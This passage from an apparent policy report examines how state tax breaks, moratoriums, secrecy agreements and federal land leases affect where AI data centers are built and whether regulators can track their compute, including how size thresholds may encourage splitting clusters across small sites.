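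There is less evidence of a general move abroad. Around 2024 the think tank IFP warned that, if power trends continued, most new AI data center capacity would have to be built outside the United States. It cited a 5-gigawatt campus that Scala was promoting in Brazil and Microsoft's investment in G42. A year or so later, BloombergNEF found that about three-quarters of the data center capacity under construction worldwide was in the United States. Developers got around much of the power shortage by generating their own electricity. Local bans are a different obstacle, but a company rejected by one Ohio township can still try thousands of others.

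### Rules that favor small sites

Splitting is the response that would matter most to an overseer, and several of the new rules encourage it.

| Rule | What it does | Size it favors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York's moratorium | pauses data centers above 50 MW | 50 MW or less |
| Maine's vetoed bill | would have blocked data centers above 20 MW | 20 MW or less |
| Grove City, Ohio, Issue 28 | requires a local vote above 20 MW, 50 acres or 500,000 gallons of water a day | below all three limits |
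| Florida's sales-tax exemption | excludes data centers below 100 MW of IT power | 100 MW or more |

A developer who wanted 200 megawatts in New York could propose four 50-megawatt sites in different counties. Each would hold roughly 40,000 to 46,000 H100e, slightly below the 50,500 H100s at which the 2023 executive order's cluster test began and well below the usual minimum for Epoch AI's database. A moratorium meant to protect the grid could therefore leave the state with more sites that are harder to find.

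In Florida, a company that splits a large data center project into small sites loses the state's tax exemption. Since August 2025, only data centers with at least 100 megawatts of IT power have qualified, and each owner or tenant must account for at least 1 megawatt.

Most investment minimums are too low to discourage splitting. Georgia requires $250 million in its larger counties, which pays for only about 6.6 megawatts at Epoch AI's price. A company could divide a gigawatt among 150 Georgia sites and claim the exemption at every one if it created 25 jobs at each. The minimum is $25 million and five jobs in the smallest counties, because the legislature wanted to spread investment to rural areas.

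### Conditions a deal could carry

A government that can't decide where a cluster goes can still ask for something in return for a tax break or a permit. For AI oversight, the most useful conditions would be:

- a report of the site's IT power and the number and type of its chips, updated when they change
- the names of the hardware's owner and of any customer that uses a large share of it
- a list of high-capacity network links to other sites
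- entry for inspectors
- minimum security standards for the building and for the models stored there

State tax breaks already come with conditions, mostly about jobs and money. Washington's rules cover employment, sustainability, floor area and reporting. Georgia requires annual reports and a minimum investment, and can demand a performance bond of up to $20 million that the company loses if it invests too little. Voters in Perry, Ohio, voted in November to require developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. An overseer couldn't use any of these requirements to find out how much compute a site has or who uses it. Florida comes closer, because it has to establish a site's IT power and each tenant's share to apply its exemption.

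Tax offices may already have some of this information. Many states let local governments tax business equipment, valued by its purchase price and age. To show what a typical project near Atlanta pays, Justice and Shepherd combined four real ones into a "representative" data center with $1.81 billion of servers and other electrical equipment. If all of that were AI hardware, it would pay for about 45,000 chips at the roughly $40,000 per GPU in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. An overseer could compare such a figure with the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. But some companies delay new equipment until after the assessor's annual valuation date, so a recent upgrade could be missing from the records for most of a year.

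Any condition also needs a penalty large enough to matter to the company. The sales tax on a one-gigawatt site would be about $2.2 billion in the first year, so a $20 million bond is less than 1 percent of what the exemption is worth. Losing the exemption would be a much stronger threat. Someone also has to check that companies file their reports. Justice and Shepherd had to estimate spending for some years partly because so many Georgia data centers hadn't filed theirs.

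Because states compete for data centers, a state that sets strict conditions risks losing them to another. Between 2012 and 2016, a third of states lowered the requirements for their data center incentives. States could probably still require a simple capacity report, because it costs a company almost nothing compared with a tax break worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would object more to naming their customers or admitting inspectors, and could choose a state without those requirements. Congress could prevent this by setting the same conditions everywhere, and a national agency would also be better placed to add up capacity across sites in different states.

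### Secrecy agreements

Some local officials sign secrecy agreements that work against such conditions. An official who has promised not to reveal the company behind a project can't easily tell neighbors, analysts or other agencies how large the project will be.

Tax confidentiality has a similar effect even without an agreement. In 2022 so few companies were using Georgia's exemption that publishing totals could have exposed individual taxpayers, so the researchers had to rely on press releases, directories and interviews. By 2025 the state could supply information on 34 data centers that were using the exemption or had applied for it. Local deals were still hard to study, and Justice and Shepherd got data on only four large projects in the Atlanta area, with a total of nine buildings. They combined the data from all four so that nobody could identify any single deal.

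Developers have reason to keep their plans secret, because competitors can learn from them and landowners may raise their prices if they know who is buying. Publicity can also stop a project. In November, voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected the terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the data center company EdgeConneX.

However, an overseer doesn't need to publish what it learns. A state could ban secrecy agreements that prevent officials from informing regulators, and require companies that take a tax break to let the tax office share their records with a designated agency. Neither competitors nor residents would see the details, so this would not reduce local distrust.

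### Federal land

A federal agency that leases land to a data center can write oversight conditions into the lease. President Biden's Executive Order 14141, from January 2025, told the Defense and Energy Departments to offer sites for large AI data centers. The leases would have required developers to follow security standards and work with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models at those sites.

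President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with one that also opens federal land to data centers but is mainly meant to speed up permits. That month, the Energy Department picked four of its own sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Federal land will attract developers only if it comes with power. A lease that offered a quick grid connection would be worth far more to them than a sales-tax exemption, so it could carry stricter conditions. The choice of land also matters for international agreements. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, and that advice applies to leases on military bases.

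### Whether to bring clusters together

Security is a strong reason to concentrate the most advanced models at a few sites. IFP argues that many of the necessary defenses belong in the data center, and that private companies lack the expertise and often the incentive to build them. If a company trains or runs a model at ten sites, each has a copy that someone could steal, so all ten need the same expensive protection.

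Spreading chips across several sites limits the damage from outages and physical attacks. A storm, a sabotaged substation or a missile could disable all of a company's chips if they were in one place, but only a tenth of them if they were split equally among ten sites. A government that depends on AI services should therefore want several sites, unless it cares more about theft, in which case it should prefer fewer.

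Concentrating data centers in one area also strains the local grid, as Chen and colleagues warn. Georgia Power has said it may need up to 10,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, about 80 percent of it for data centers. Justice and Shepherd project that new data centers could raise the state's electricity demand by 49 percent by 2030. If companies build fewer data centers than they announced, other customers may have to pay for the unused power plants.

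People who live near a large site bear these risks, while the benefits of easier inspection go mostly to people elsewhere. Local taxes partly compensate nearby residents. Even after its tax reduction, the representative data center near Atlanta pays $27.8 million a year in property tax. The November votes suggest that many communities don't consider such payments enough.

A large campus can have many tenants, so concentrating chips in fewer places doesn't have to leave fewer companies in control of them. Florida's minimum of 1 megawatt per tenant is enough to power about 1,100 H100e, which a small AI company could afford to rent. But subsidies that only the largest developers can claim would strengthen them, and a government that controlled the power supply of a few huge campuses could shut down a large part of the industry at once.

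Most of the possible reduction in inspectors comes from avoiding very small sites, so the chips don't need to be concentrated in a handful of giant ones. If the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 had been in 50 sites of about 290 megawatts each instead of 3,200 small ones, keeping a permanent team of five at each site would have required 250 inspectors instead of 16,000. Going from 50 sites to five would reduce the number by only another 225, and each site would need nearly 3 gigawatts.
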